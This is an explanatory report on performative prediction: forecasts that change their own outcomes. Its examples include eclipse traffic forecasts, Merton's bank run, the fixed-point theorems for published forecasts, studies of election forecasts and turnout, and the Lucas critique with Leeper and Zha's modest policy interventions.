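# Performative prediction and reflexivity: when a powerful agent changes the world it is predicting

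## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Economists and sociologists have studied such predictions under several names for about a century, and machine learning researchers have studied them since 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance carries out an act instead of describing one, as when someone apologizes by saying "I apologize."

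Years ahead, astronomers had computed the path that the moon's shadow would take across Spain on 12 August 2026, and nothing they published could have changed it. But forecasts of that day's traffic were performative, because publishing them could change the traffic. Four days before the eclipse, the Spanish science ministry estimated that it would cause between 400,000 and 1.5 million extra trips into the band of totality, where the moon covers the sun completely. The estimate came with advice that people plan the trip carefully, and stay put if they could already see the total eclipse from where they were, according to Europa Press' *La movilidad el 12 de agosto podría duplicarse por el eclipse* (2026). *¿Vas a viajar para ver el eclipse?* (Gonzàlez, 2026) reported that the traffic authority also asked drivers to spread out their journeys home. Drivers who took the advice changed the traffic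 that the ministry had forecast.

This makes such a forecast hard to evaluate. By early evening, before the drive home, the interior minister had seen only small incidents, according to Europa Press' *Marlaska afirma que la jornada del eclipse discurre "razonablemente bien"* (2026). But even a quiet night on the roads could not have shown that the ministry had estimated badly, because the warning might have kept the roads quiet.

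The eclipse forecast did affect hotel prices. Rooms in Reykjavík, which was also in the eclipse's path, averaged more than $1,000 for the night, roughly double the 2025 rates, according to ABC11's *Millions crowd Spanish cities to see country's first total solar eclipse* (2026). A forecast can strongly affect hotel prices without affecting the eclipse itself, so it only makes sense to call a prediction performative with respect to a particular outcome.

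### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private from public predictions in 1954. A private prediction has no effect on the outcome, usually because the forecaster tells nobody, while a public prediction can change the course of events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) adopt both terms in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, their survey of the machine-learning work.

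A public prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes itself true. The sociologist Merton (1948) coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and gave the standard example, a fictional bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton used the term only for beliefs that start out false, but later usage is often broader. Other writers have since rediscovered or renamed the idea several times. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among the alternative names.

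A self-defeating prediction keeps itself from coming true. Merton called this the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Digital services now constantly make both self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, which makes the road busy.

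Forecasters sometimes want their predictions to be wrong. Smithsonian Magazine's *Planning a Road Trip for the Total Solar Eclipse?* reports that fatal crashes per hour rose by 31 percent over the three days around the American eclipse of August 2017, probably because of extra traffic rather than darkness. According to UBC News' *Solar eclipses associated with increased traffic fatalities* (2024), the researchers who had counted the 46 extra deaths published the figure, along with safety advice, just before North America's next total eclipse in 2024. If their warning had made drivers cautious enough to prevent a second surge, the forecast would have been wrong, and that would have been a good result. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes between needing a prediction to be accurate and wanting it to influence the outcome, and gives the example of predicting an illness in order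 to prevent it.

### The response function and its fixed point

To get a public prediction right, a forecaster has to know the response function: the rule that gives the outcome which follows when someone publishes a particular prediction or acts on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write it as

y = R(ŷ)

where ŷ is the prediction and y is the outcome. A fixed point is a prediction that comes true once its own effect on the outcome is part of the reckoning, so that ŷ = R(ŷ).

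Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of driving home from a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and a small country road looks quicker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country road takes 12 minutes if the navigation service publishes no time for it, so 12 minutes is a correct private prediction. If the service does publish a time, then the shorter that time is, the more drivers take the country road. Let the resulting drive time be R(ŷ) = 45 − ½ŷ minutes, where ŷ is the published time. If the service publishes 12 minutes, so many cars arrive that the drive takes 39. If it publishes 40, most drivers stay away and the drive takes 25. If it publishes 30, the drive takes 30, so the fixed point is 30 minutes, much longer than the 12 minutes the drive takes when no time is published.

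Grunberg, Modigliani and Herbert Simon proved that a fixed point exists whenever the outcome is bounded and R is continuous, but some responses are discontinuous. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example. If the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, the authorities impose social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise, they do nothing and many cases follow. Any forecast they respond to in this way is therefore wrong. A forecaster can avoid the problem by predicting many cases without distancing and few cases with it, because both conditional statements stay true whatever the authorities do.

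There can also be more than one fixed point. In Merton's story, "the bank will fail" comes true if depositors believe it, but so does "the bank will survive". Accuracy gives a forecaster no reason to choose one announcement over the other, though depositors would surely prefer the bank to survive. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows something similar in a far more general setting. A forecaster can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and are still calibrated (about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen, for example), but these predictions are not always desirable.

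A prediction does not have to be published to change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020), which founded the machine-learning field, starts with the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. The bank does not announce its estimate, but it charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe American school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then spend extra resources on them. If the help works, the prediction of failure leads to the pupils graduating. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as a causal intervention in the population it concerns. An action based on a model therefore has a response function, just as a published forecast does, and raises the same questions.

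### Influence is not foresight

Influence is how much the outcome moves when the agent's prediction or action changes by one unit. On the country road, it is the slope of R, so each one-minute change in the time shown on the screen changes the actual driving time by half a minute. A single driver who takes the road because she guesses it is clear adds only one car, so she can treat the traffic as given. A navigation service that advises thousands of drivers at once has to account for how its advice changes the traffic. Similarly, a small saver moving money between accounts can take the interest rate as given, but a central bank sets the rate and then has to forecast an economy full of people who are responding to it. An agent is large relative to its world when its own influence accounts for a substantial part of what moves the outcomes it is trying to predict. An agent can have this much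 influence without money or staff, for example by starting a rumour that enough bank depositors believe.

Foresight is how accurately an agent predicts outcomes, including the effects of its own actions. An agent can have a great deal of foresight and no influence, or the reverse. Astronomers predict eclipses very accurately but can't affect them. Whoever started the rumour about the bank had a great deal of influence but may not have foreseen any of the effects.

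Greater influence can increase the errors of an agent with poor foresight without affecting one with perfect foresight. In the concert example, if the service has more users, so that R(ŷ) = 90 − 2ŷ, the fixed point is still 30, but a service that publishes 29 now misses by three minutes instead of one and a half. If it tries to correct itself by publishing whatever the drive took the night before, its forecasts run 29, 32, 26, 38, 14 and get steadily worse. A service that knows R publishes 30 and is exactly right at either level of influence.

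When people move towards a forecast instead of away from it, the forecast becomes more accurate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this effect as a weighted average. If an event has probability p when nobody forecasts it, and an expert announces p̂, the probability becomes αp̂ + (1 − α)p, where α is the expert's influence. At α = 0 the announcement changes nothing. As α grows, the probability moves closer to the announcement and the expert's error shrinks. At α = 1 every announcement is correct, even if the expert knows nothing about the event.

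The same paper models reversion, in which extreme forecasts push the probability back towards one half. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay at home because forecasters have called victory nearly certain. Under the paper's formula, a candidate who would have a 90 percent chance of winning without a forecast drops to about 64 percent if the expert announces 90 percent. If the expert instead announces about 78 percent, the probability matches the forecast. That forecast is accurate, but the election is now harder to predict than before the announcement. Perfect foresight does not prevent this, because the extra uncertainty is in the event itself.

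### Three senses of "predictable"

An agent's surroundings can become less predictable in one sense of the word but not in another, as the cases below show. Suppose the navigation service has operated around the concert hall for years and balances traffic across the roads so well that every drive home takes about thirty minutes.

- **Absolute predictability** is how small the agent's forecast errors are: the service forecasts thirty minutes and is seldom off by more than one.
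- **Relative predictability** is how much better a forecast does than a naive guess such as "no change" or the long-run average: the service's elaborate model hardly beats a driver who says "thirty, as always".
- **Counterfactual predictability** is how well an agent can say what would happen under a policy it has not been following: the service has no record of a night on which it sent everybody down the country road, or of a night on which it sent out no advice at all.

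An agent can lose counterfactual predictability without noticing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a firm cannot in general learn from data collected while using one model how a different model would perform in use. They compare a model that looks optimal on data produced by its own use to an echo chamber. Likewise, in the epidemic example, authorities who always impose distancing never find out whether the forecast of "many cases without it" was true.

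Merton applied his idea mainly to racial discrimination in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Excluded workers who could get few other jobs had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists took this as confirmation. Their forecasts were accurate while the exclusion lasted, but they were wrong about what would happen if the unions admitted Black workers. On Merton's account, when Black workers gained admission to unions in some industries, strikebreaking by them virtually disappeared there.

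### The question, and the order of the cases

Intuitively, as an agent gains influence, its surroundings could become harder for it to predict even as its foresight improves, because its actions lead to new situations that no existing data describe. Economists know a version of this worry as the Lucas critique, which argues that relationships estimated under one policy may fail under another because people change their behaviour when policy changes. The investor George Soros has a related idea, reflexivity, which holds that participants' beliefs and the situation those beliefs are about influence each other. It is equally intuitive that growing influence should not make prediction harder, because a powerful agent can hold things steady. It can correct whatever drifts off course, and it need not foresee a disturbance that it can cancel afterwards.

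Drift favours one intuition and reversion the other, and which of them applies depends on how people respond. Definitions can't settle that, so the report examines eight cases. The first involve forecasters who only publish, followed by central bankers and traders who put money behind their forecasts, and then lenders and digital platforms whose models make predictions about their own customers and users. The last two involve AI systems whose answers change the world they are asked about, and an AI agent whose actions are large relative to its world.

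## Published forecasts of elections and prices

In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service forecast business conditions from three curves known as A, B and C. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, spent time at Harvard and concluded that such forecasting was impossible. In a 1928 book he objected that an economy is too complex to follow regular patterns. He also objected that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", a problem that would remain even if the patterns existed. Friedman (2014) quotes the line in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the first American economic forecasters.

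Morgenstern illustrated the problem with the struggle between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty. Each man tries to guess correctly what the other will do and act on it, but each guess changes what the other should do. Morgenstern thought an economic forecaster was in the same position, but with many opponents instead of one. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he believed the problem affected predictions about society in general but not predictions about nature.

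He was right that an authoritative forecast changes the outcome, but the forecast can still be correct if it is a fixed point, like the thirty-minute forecast for the country road. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani studied when such a forecast exists for prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied the same question for election polls. Polls can produce a bandwagon effect (voters join the candidate who is ahead) or an underdog effect (they rally to the one who is behind).

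### A forecast that survives publication

Both papers showed that a fixed point exists if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous. Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome.

For a single number between 0 and 1, such as a vote share, the proof is short. Let g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast. The outcome can't fall below a forecast of 0 or rise above a forecast of 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Since R is continuous, g is too, so g must equal zero for some ŷ from 0 to 1, and there R(ŷ) = ŷ. Simon illustrated this with a square and its diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

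Take a bandwagon effect in which every ten points added to the forecast add three points to the vote:

R(ŷ) = 0.4 + 0.3ŷ

The fixed point is 0.4/0.7, or about 57.1 percent. Suppose the candidate would have got 52 percent if nobody had published a forecast. If a pollster measures this perfectly and publishes 52, the candidate gets 55.6. Publishing 55.6 would have produced 56.7, and publishing 56.7 would have produced 57.0. This is the endless chain of reactions and counter-reactions that worried Morgenstern, but each step is only three-tenths as long as the one before, so the chain converges to 57.1. With a steeper response, a fixed point still exists, but the chain can move away from it, as it did on the drive home from the concert once the navigation service had more users.

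If the result does not vary continuously with the published forecast, there may be no forecast that comes true once published. Suppose that a forecast of 50 percent or more makes complacent supporters stay at home, so the candidate gets 45 percent of the vote. Any lower forecast alarms them into voting, and the candidate gets 55 percent. Any forecast of victory then makes the candidate lose, and every possible forecast is wrong by at least five points.

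Real electorates probably don't jump like this, because supporters differ in how safe a lead has to look before they stay at home. If their thresholds range evenly from 45 to 55 percent, the response falls gradually instead of all at once, and a forecast of 50 percent comes true. R still moves in steps because votes are whole numbers, but a step of one vote in a million makes no practical difference to a pollster. Jumps are more likely where a single institution follows a fixed rule, as the authorities do in the epidemic example.

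### Knowing the response

The idea of a forecast that is still right after everyone has acted on it helped start the rational expectations revolution in economic theory, which the next section covers. But Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem only establishes that a correct forecast exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that to find it, their forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast.

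The accuracy of a published price forecast can depend on how many people believe it. In an invented example, potato growers decide how much to plant from the price they expect, and if they expect an average of e dollars a sack, the price turns out to be 12 − ½e. If they all believe a forecast of $8, the price is $8. If only half believe it and the rest expect last year's $10, the average expectation is $9 and the price is $7.50. A forecaster who knew everything about the potato market but wrongly assumed that every grower would believe her would therefore publish $8 and be 50 cents too high. The correct forecast would have been $7.60.

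Errors in a public forecast can have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 extension by Rothschild in which farm prices move in cycles from season to season. The swings shrink and the price settles if the public forecast is perfect, but the price never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect. In some economies, nobody could publish a correct forecast, however much they knew about the response to it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a model of a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

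Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging because people in it revise expectations that turn out to be wrong. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even if she doesn't know how much people will believe it. If everybody is a tracker and believes her completely, she can make a correct public prediction even where no correct private one is possible, because her announcement determines what everybody does.

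A published election forecast can be accurate because it influenced the vote. Suppose that supporters of a small party will vote for it only if it looks viable, so that a forecast of 5 percent and a forecast of 30 percent would each come true if published. A pollster who publishes the 5 percent forecast will be accurate, but may have ruined the chances of a party that many voters preferred. The same choice between several fixed points, meaning forecasts that come true once published, arises with AI predictors.

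### Calibrated forecasts

Juan Carlos Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* supplies the missing method, at least for forecasters who can try many times. They don't need to know R beforehand, and R may jump. What they get is somewhat weaker than a fixed point:

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

Here x is what the forecaster knows about a case (a pupil's past marks, for example), p is the forecast, y is the outcome, E is the average over cases, and ε is a small tolerance. The function c is a test that selects certain forecasts and weights their errors. If c is 1 for every case, the condition is that forecasts match outcomes on average, which is the guarantee studied in the 1954 papers. If c selects the forecasts of one value, the condition is ordinary calibration. c can also select a group, such as the girls given a 70 percent chance of graduating, and then the forecasts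 must be calibrated within that group too. Forecasts that pass a list of such tests are called "multicalibrated".

One algorithm that achieves this, known as K29, uses its own past errors. For each possible next forecast, it adds up the earlier errors, y − p, giving more weight to those from similar cases and forecasts. A positive total means that similar forecasts have tended to be too low, and a negative total means that they have tended to be too high. The algorithm publishes a forecast for which the total is zero. If there is none, it publishes 1 when the totals are all positive and 0 when they are all negative. Its guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also holds when the public merely reacts to the forecast.

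The forecaster then has one prediction rule from each round and picks one at random for each new case. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of past cases, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many cases. A large school system could collect that many, but the United States has held only sixty presidential elections.

Randomness also helps where there is no fixed point. In the election where the candidate gets either 45 or 55 percent, a pollster could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 50 or 49.9. Her forecasts would then average about 50, and so would the results. (Game theory resolves Holmes and Moriarty's guessing match in much the same way, by having each man choose at random.) But each forecast would still be off by about five points, and anyone who kept separate records for 49.9 and 50 would notice the error. The forecasts pass only tests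 that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

Perdomo gives another reason to think that calibrated forecasts can be undesirable. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 if the published forecast p is one half or less, and p − 0.01 if it is more. A forecaster who picks at random between one half and a number just above it is calibrated in the same sense. But the event then happens about half the time, so her average squared error is about 0.25. That is as bad as any forecast can do here, and no better than always guessing the long-run average. If she had always announced 0, the event would have happened one time in a hundred and her average squared error would have been 0.01.

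Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events as well as match them, which means reducing its error by changing what happens. That is correct if accuracy is the only goal, but it would be bad for a pollster to improve her record by announcing that a candidate has no chance and so causing the candidate to lose. If announcing that a pupil had no chance of dropping out kept the pupil in school, however, that would be both the most accurate forecast and the kindest. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the measure of success has to include which outcomes are wanted, as Perdomo's framework allows.

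### Do election forecasts change elections?

Before the 2016 American presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning. Clinton later wondered how many people had thought "it was in the bag". *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments on whether such forecasts keep voters at home.

A forecast of a candidate's chance of winning makes a race look far less close than a forecast of the vote share does. In one study, 4,151 people saw forecasts of a hypothetical Senate race in which 55 percent of the vote corresponded to an 87 percent chance of victory. People who saw only the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote, while those who saw only the chance of winning expected 64.6 percent, a landslide.

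The evidence for an effect on behaviour comes from a second experiment, a voting game with 1,171 players and five rounds each. Players started with $15, joined one of two teams at random, and could pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning, which the researchers had both set at random. When the chance was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percent, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9 percent. The vote share had no detectable effect, but the experiment doesn't clearly show that the two numbers affect voting differently, because the estimated effect per point was similar for both. The vote share only ranged from 40 to 60 percent, and its estimate was much noisier.

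A forecast that lowers turnout changes the vote share only if it keeps more of one side's supporters at home. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no sign that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing one. Their argument that forecasts may have hurt Clinton therefore depends on who read them, and the sites that published win probabilities did have left-leaning audiences. If a fifth of the electorate followed the forecasts, 5 percent of those people stayed at home as a result, and two-thirds of those who stayed at home were Democrats, Clinton's margin would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point. That is more than the 0.2 points by which she lost Michigan, but less than her deficits in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

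The paper started an argument, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). The forecaster Nate Silver said the experiment had found people underconfident, not overconfident. Gelman could see no evidence for that, but people told that the candidate had an 87 percent chance of winning put it at about 70 percent on average, which is some evidence of underconfidence. They were too cautious about who would win and expected too large a margin, perhaps because many didn't distinguish the chance of winning from the margin. In the survey, 38 percent gave the same number for both.

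Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, raised a more serious objection. Their four studies of voting intentions, with 854 people in all, found no significant effect. Westwood's team replied that people can easily say they will vote and then not do so. In their own survey 93 percent said they would vote, which left little room for an effect to show. Urminsky also pointed out that win probabilities mislead people least in close races, where a few abstentions could change the result, and most in lopsided races, where changing it would take a great many. Gelman said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

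Evidence from real elections suggests that close polls have little effect on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with over 16,000 voters in 13 states during the 2010 elections for governor. They showed some voters the poll with the narrowest gap between the candidates and others the poll with the widest, then checked official records to see who had voted. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but not whether they voted. In 2014 the team sent postcards with similar information to about 80,000 households. Including people who got no postcard, this experiment covered 1.38 million voters, enough to rule out an increase in turnout of more than 0.8 percentage points from seeing a close poll rather than one that was not close.

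These results don't directly contradict the voting game, since Gerber and colleagues used polls rather than win probabilities, and some people surely didn't read the postcards. Stronger information may have stronger effects. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories that used to vote after exit polls had come out, which estimated that this reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. But those voters more or less knew the result. For ordinary pre-election forecasts, a pollster who ignored voters' response to the forecast would probably lose little accuracy. A much bigger problem is that a poll's total error is often about twice the sampling error that the pollster reports.

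Prices can react to a forecast more sharply than voters do. On the night of the 2018 midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House of Representatives, which they went on to lose. During the error, the odds on the betting market PredictIt also moved above even for the Republicans, and yields on US government bonds rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. The forecast may have moved the bond market, one of the largest markets in the world, even though it could not affect votes already cast. One episode can't prove this, but financial experts thought the move unlikely to be noise because little else was happening at that hour.

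A forecaster with wide reach can still be accurate, but her accuracy depends on knowing how people will respond to her forecasts, and a good record is a poor way to learn that. A pollster who has found the fixed point in the bandwagon example publishes 57.1 percent and gets 57.1 percent in every election. Her record looks the same as that of an accurate pollster whom nobody reads. It gives her one point on R but not its slope, so if her readers start to trust her more or less, she can't work out what to publish next. To learn the slope, she would have to publish a forecast that she expects to be wrong.

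## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of almost a century of British data, in which wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists drew similar "Phillips curves" for price inflation, and it soon seemed that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. The large statistical models that forecasters used in the 1960s included Phillips curve equations, and economists simulated those models to advise governments. The idea that permanent inflation brings permanent prosperity had gone from "obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy", as the American economist Robert Lucas complained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

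Between 1963 and 1969 the American economy moved along the Phillips curve, with unemployment falling from 5.7 to 3.5 percent and inflation rising from about 1 percent to more than 5. Spending on the Vietnam War contributed, so the period isn't a clean test of the curve. By 1971 unemployment was back at 5.9 percent, but inflation was still above 4. In 1975 both were above 8 percent. The jump in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 explains part of the 1975 figures, but not those for 1971. According to Lucas, the models had forecast the start of the inflation roughly correctly, but not the unfavourable shift in the curve that followed.

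Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had already argued in the late 1960s that a permanent change in inflation would not change average unemployment, because people would come to expect the new rate.

### Rational expectations

Lucas took his theory of expectations from Muth's *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), a paper about markets like farming, where producers have to decide how much to make before they know the price. Muth proposed that people's expectations are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory.

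The potato growers of the previous section show why this might be so. When they expect a price of e dollars, they get 12 − ½e. If they all expect last year's $10, the price will be $7, and anyone who understands the market can profit by planting less than the neighbours or by selling them forecasts. Muth argued that such opportunities disappear once the average expectation matches the theory's prediction, which happens here at $8. A rational expectation is therefore a fixed point that people reach without anyone publishing it. Muth concluded that a public prediction of the kind Grunberg and Modigliani had studied would have no substantial effect unless it contained inside information.

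Muth's claim allows individual businesses to make large forecasting errors, as long as the errors mostly cancel out. He did not claim that businesses all expect the same thing or that they solve equations. In the surveys he cited, firms in the same industry disagreed considerably, but their average expectation was as accurate as the forecasts from an elaborate system of equations.

If expectations are rational in this sense, they depend on policy. If the government promised to buy potatoes whenever the price fell below $9, growers would immediately expect a different price, and an equation estimated from their past behaviour would no longer describe what they do.

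### Why the trade-off disappears

Lucas applied the same reasoning to a whole economy. Suppose a baker's bread sells for 4 percent more than she expected. Baking more is profitable if customers want more bread, but not if all prices have risen by 4 percent, because then her flour and rent cost 4 percent more too. She can't see the general price level, so she guesses that both causes played a part and bakes somewhat more. When prices in general rise faster than expected, producers everywhere make this mistake, and unemployment falls.

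Lucas wrote the model in terms of output. In terms of unemployment, it amounts to

u = u* − b(π − πᵉ)

where u is unemployment, u* is its level when inflation surprises nobody, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the strength of the response.

Suppose u* is 5 percent and b is one half (both numbers are invented). For many years inflation has switched unpredictably between 0 and 4 percent, averaging 2 percent, and everyone expects 2 percent. Unemployment is 6 percent when inflation is 0 and 4 percent when inflation is 4. An economist who plots the data finds the curve u = 6 − ½π. It fits perfectly, and adding past inflation to the equation would not improve it. She therefore tells the government that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent, and the government tries it.

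| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment according to the old curve | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average year under the old policy | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| First year of the new policy | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Later years, once people expect 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| First year back at 2 percent | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The policy works only while inflation is higher than people expect. After that, unemployment returns to its old rate and inflation is three times what it was. To keep unemployment at 3 percent, the government would have to hold inflation four points above what people expected. If people always expected last year's rate, inflation would have to be 6 percent, then 10, then 14. If people understood the plan, even raising inflation every year would fail, because they would expect each increase.

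The trade-off disappears here once people notice that inflation is 6 percent, even if they learn slowly. Rational expectations only make it disappear sooner.

Surprises also lose their force if the government uses them often. In Lucas's model, b is proportional to the share of a surprising price change that producers put down to their own market:

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is the variance of prices in individual markets relative to the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the baker attributes half of the surprise to demand for bread. If the government's repeated attempts to influence unemployment make policy erratic enough to triple σ², she attributes only a quarter of the surprise to demand for bread. Then b falls from one half to one quarter, which halves the government's influence over unemployment.

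Economists had tested Friedman and Phelps's claim by simulating permanent inflation in most of the major forecasting models, and all of these models appeared to refute it. Lucas showed that such tests had no bearing on the claim. Suppose that 60 percent of any change in inflation carries over into the next year, that people know this, and that each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by 0.5 points. The data will then show that a point of inflation this year lowers unemployment by 0.5 points, while a point of inflation last year raises it by 0.3. Economists usually added these effects together and concluded that each point of permanent inflation lowers unemployment by 0.2 points, even though the true effect in the model is zero.

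### What fails and what survives

After seeing unemployment of 5 percent instead of 3, the economist in the example could have raised the constant in her equation from 6 to 8 and forecast correctly the next year. Real forecasters routinely adjusted their equations this way, by the average of their recent errors. Lucas thought the practice sensible and their success at short-term forecasting beyond question. But the adjusted equation, u = 8 − ½π, is no better a guide to policy than the original. It implies that 10 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent, which would again be true only until people came to expect that inflation.

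So the critique is mainly about counterfactual predictability. Forecasters could use the old curve to predict unemployment while policy stayed the same, but not to predict what would happen if 6 percent inflation became the settled policy. The curve's excellent fit to past data was no evidence that it could predict this. Absolute predictability may survive, because forecasters can keep correcting small errors as people adapt, but it can fail when a relationship shifts suddenly. If a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, for example, people who know it will end keep spending much as before, so the share of after-tax income they spend jumps immediately.

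In Lucas's general argument, one set of parameters, θ, describes how households and firms behave, and another, λ, describes the government's policy rule. The standard way to evaluate a policy was to change λ and keep θ as estimated. But θ summarises decisions that people made while expecting the old policy, so it is a function of λ, and changing the rule also changes θ.

The resulting errors could be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how an investment tax credit affects firms' equipment purchases, assuming that firms treat every change in the credit as permanent. But a credit meant to fight recessions is supposed to be temporary, so that firms hurry to use it. Lucas considered a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculated that switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though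 he expected a somewhat smaller figure if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

Lucas thought economists could still evaluate policy. The equation with πᵉ gives the right answer in every row of the table because it includes what people expect. But an economist can only fill in πᵉ if people understand the policy and she knows that they do. Lucas thought that no conceivable model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. He concluded that policymakers who want to know how citizens will respond have to take them "into their confidence".

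### How large a change the public notices

Central banks often deviate slightly from their usual behaviour, and people don't rethink their whole view of monetary policy each time. The critique, read strictly, would still rule out using a simple model to advise on even a quarter-point rise in interest rates. Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, asked how far a central bank can deviate before people do rethink their view.

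"Modest Policy Interventions" (Leeper and Zha, 2003) divides the effect of a policy change into two parts. The direct effect is what happens while people still believe the central bank is following its usual policy. The expectations-formation effect is the additional effect when people start to believe the bank has switched to another policy. A linear model estimated under one policy captures only the direct effect, so its forecasts are reliable if the expectations-formation effect is small.

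An adviser can't observe beliefs, but she can check whether the direct effect is unusually large. For a forecast K months ahead, Leeper and Zha compute

η = (C₀ε_K + C₁ε_{K−1} + … + C_{K−1}ε₁) / √(C₀² + C₁² + … + C_{K−1}²)

where ε₁ to ε_K are the bank's monthly deviations from its usual behaviour, measured in standard deviations, and C_s is the effect that a deviation has s months later on the variable of interest, such as output. The top line is the total direct effect, and the bottom line is how large such a total normally gets. An intervention is "modest" if η is comfortably between −2 and 2.

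Small deviations can produce a large η if they all go in the same direction, because they don't partly cancel out as ordinary deviations do. Suppose every deviation has the same lasting effect. Deviations of two-thirds of a standard deviation each month, which wouldn't look odd in any single month, would add up to 32 standard deviations over 48 months. Ordinary deviations would typically add up to √48, or about 7, so η would be about 4.6.

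To see when beliefs matter, Leeper and Zha simulated an economy with two monetary policies. Under one, the money supply grows by about 3 percent a year, and under the other by about 13 percent. The public sees only the growth of money and uses Bayes' rule to infer which policy is in force. At the start, people are 98 percent sure it is the first. The researchers then compared two interventions of the same total size:

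- **Small and persistent:** two-thirds of a standard deviation every month for four years. People gradually changed their minds, until they thought the chance that the old policy was still in force was only 4 percent. This change in beliefs lowered output by nearly 4 percent, which cancelled almost the whole direct gain. A linear model would have forecast a lasting boom.
- **Large and brief:** eight standard deviations a month for four months, then nothing. People quickly became almost certain that policy had switched, but they changed their minds back when money growth returned to normal. After four years, the effect of their beliefs on output was only about a twentieth as large as in the persistent case.

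A brief shock can still disrupt forecasts for the first few months, so the result depends on how far ahead the adviser is looking. The result fits the 1960s rather well. American inflation was 1.6 percent in 1965, then 2.9, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.5 percent over the next four years. No single year marked a new policy, but someone who still expected less than 2 percent in 1969 would have been badly wrong.

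The result also depends on the two policies being far apart. When Leeper and Zha based them on actual American money growth since 1959, the gap narrowed, with money growing at 6.4 percent a year under one policy and 9.4 percent under the other. The persistent intervention then raised prices by 19 percent and output by 4 percent over four years. Beliefs hardly changed, even though the intervention's η for output was still 3.3. A large η therefore shows only that the linear model might fail.

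### Modest interventions at the Federal Reserve

Leeper and Zha then fitted a six-variable model to monthly American data from 1959 to 1998 and applied the statistic to decisions the Federal Reserve had faced. In September 1990, the Fed's main interest rate was 8.2 percent. For a policy of holding it there for four years, η was −7.1 for output, −4.5 for prices and 6.7 for unemployment. The Fed normally changes its rate as the economy changes, so even keeping it constant for that long would have been a drastic departure from its usual practice.

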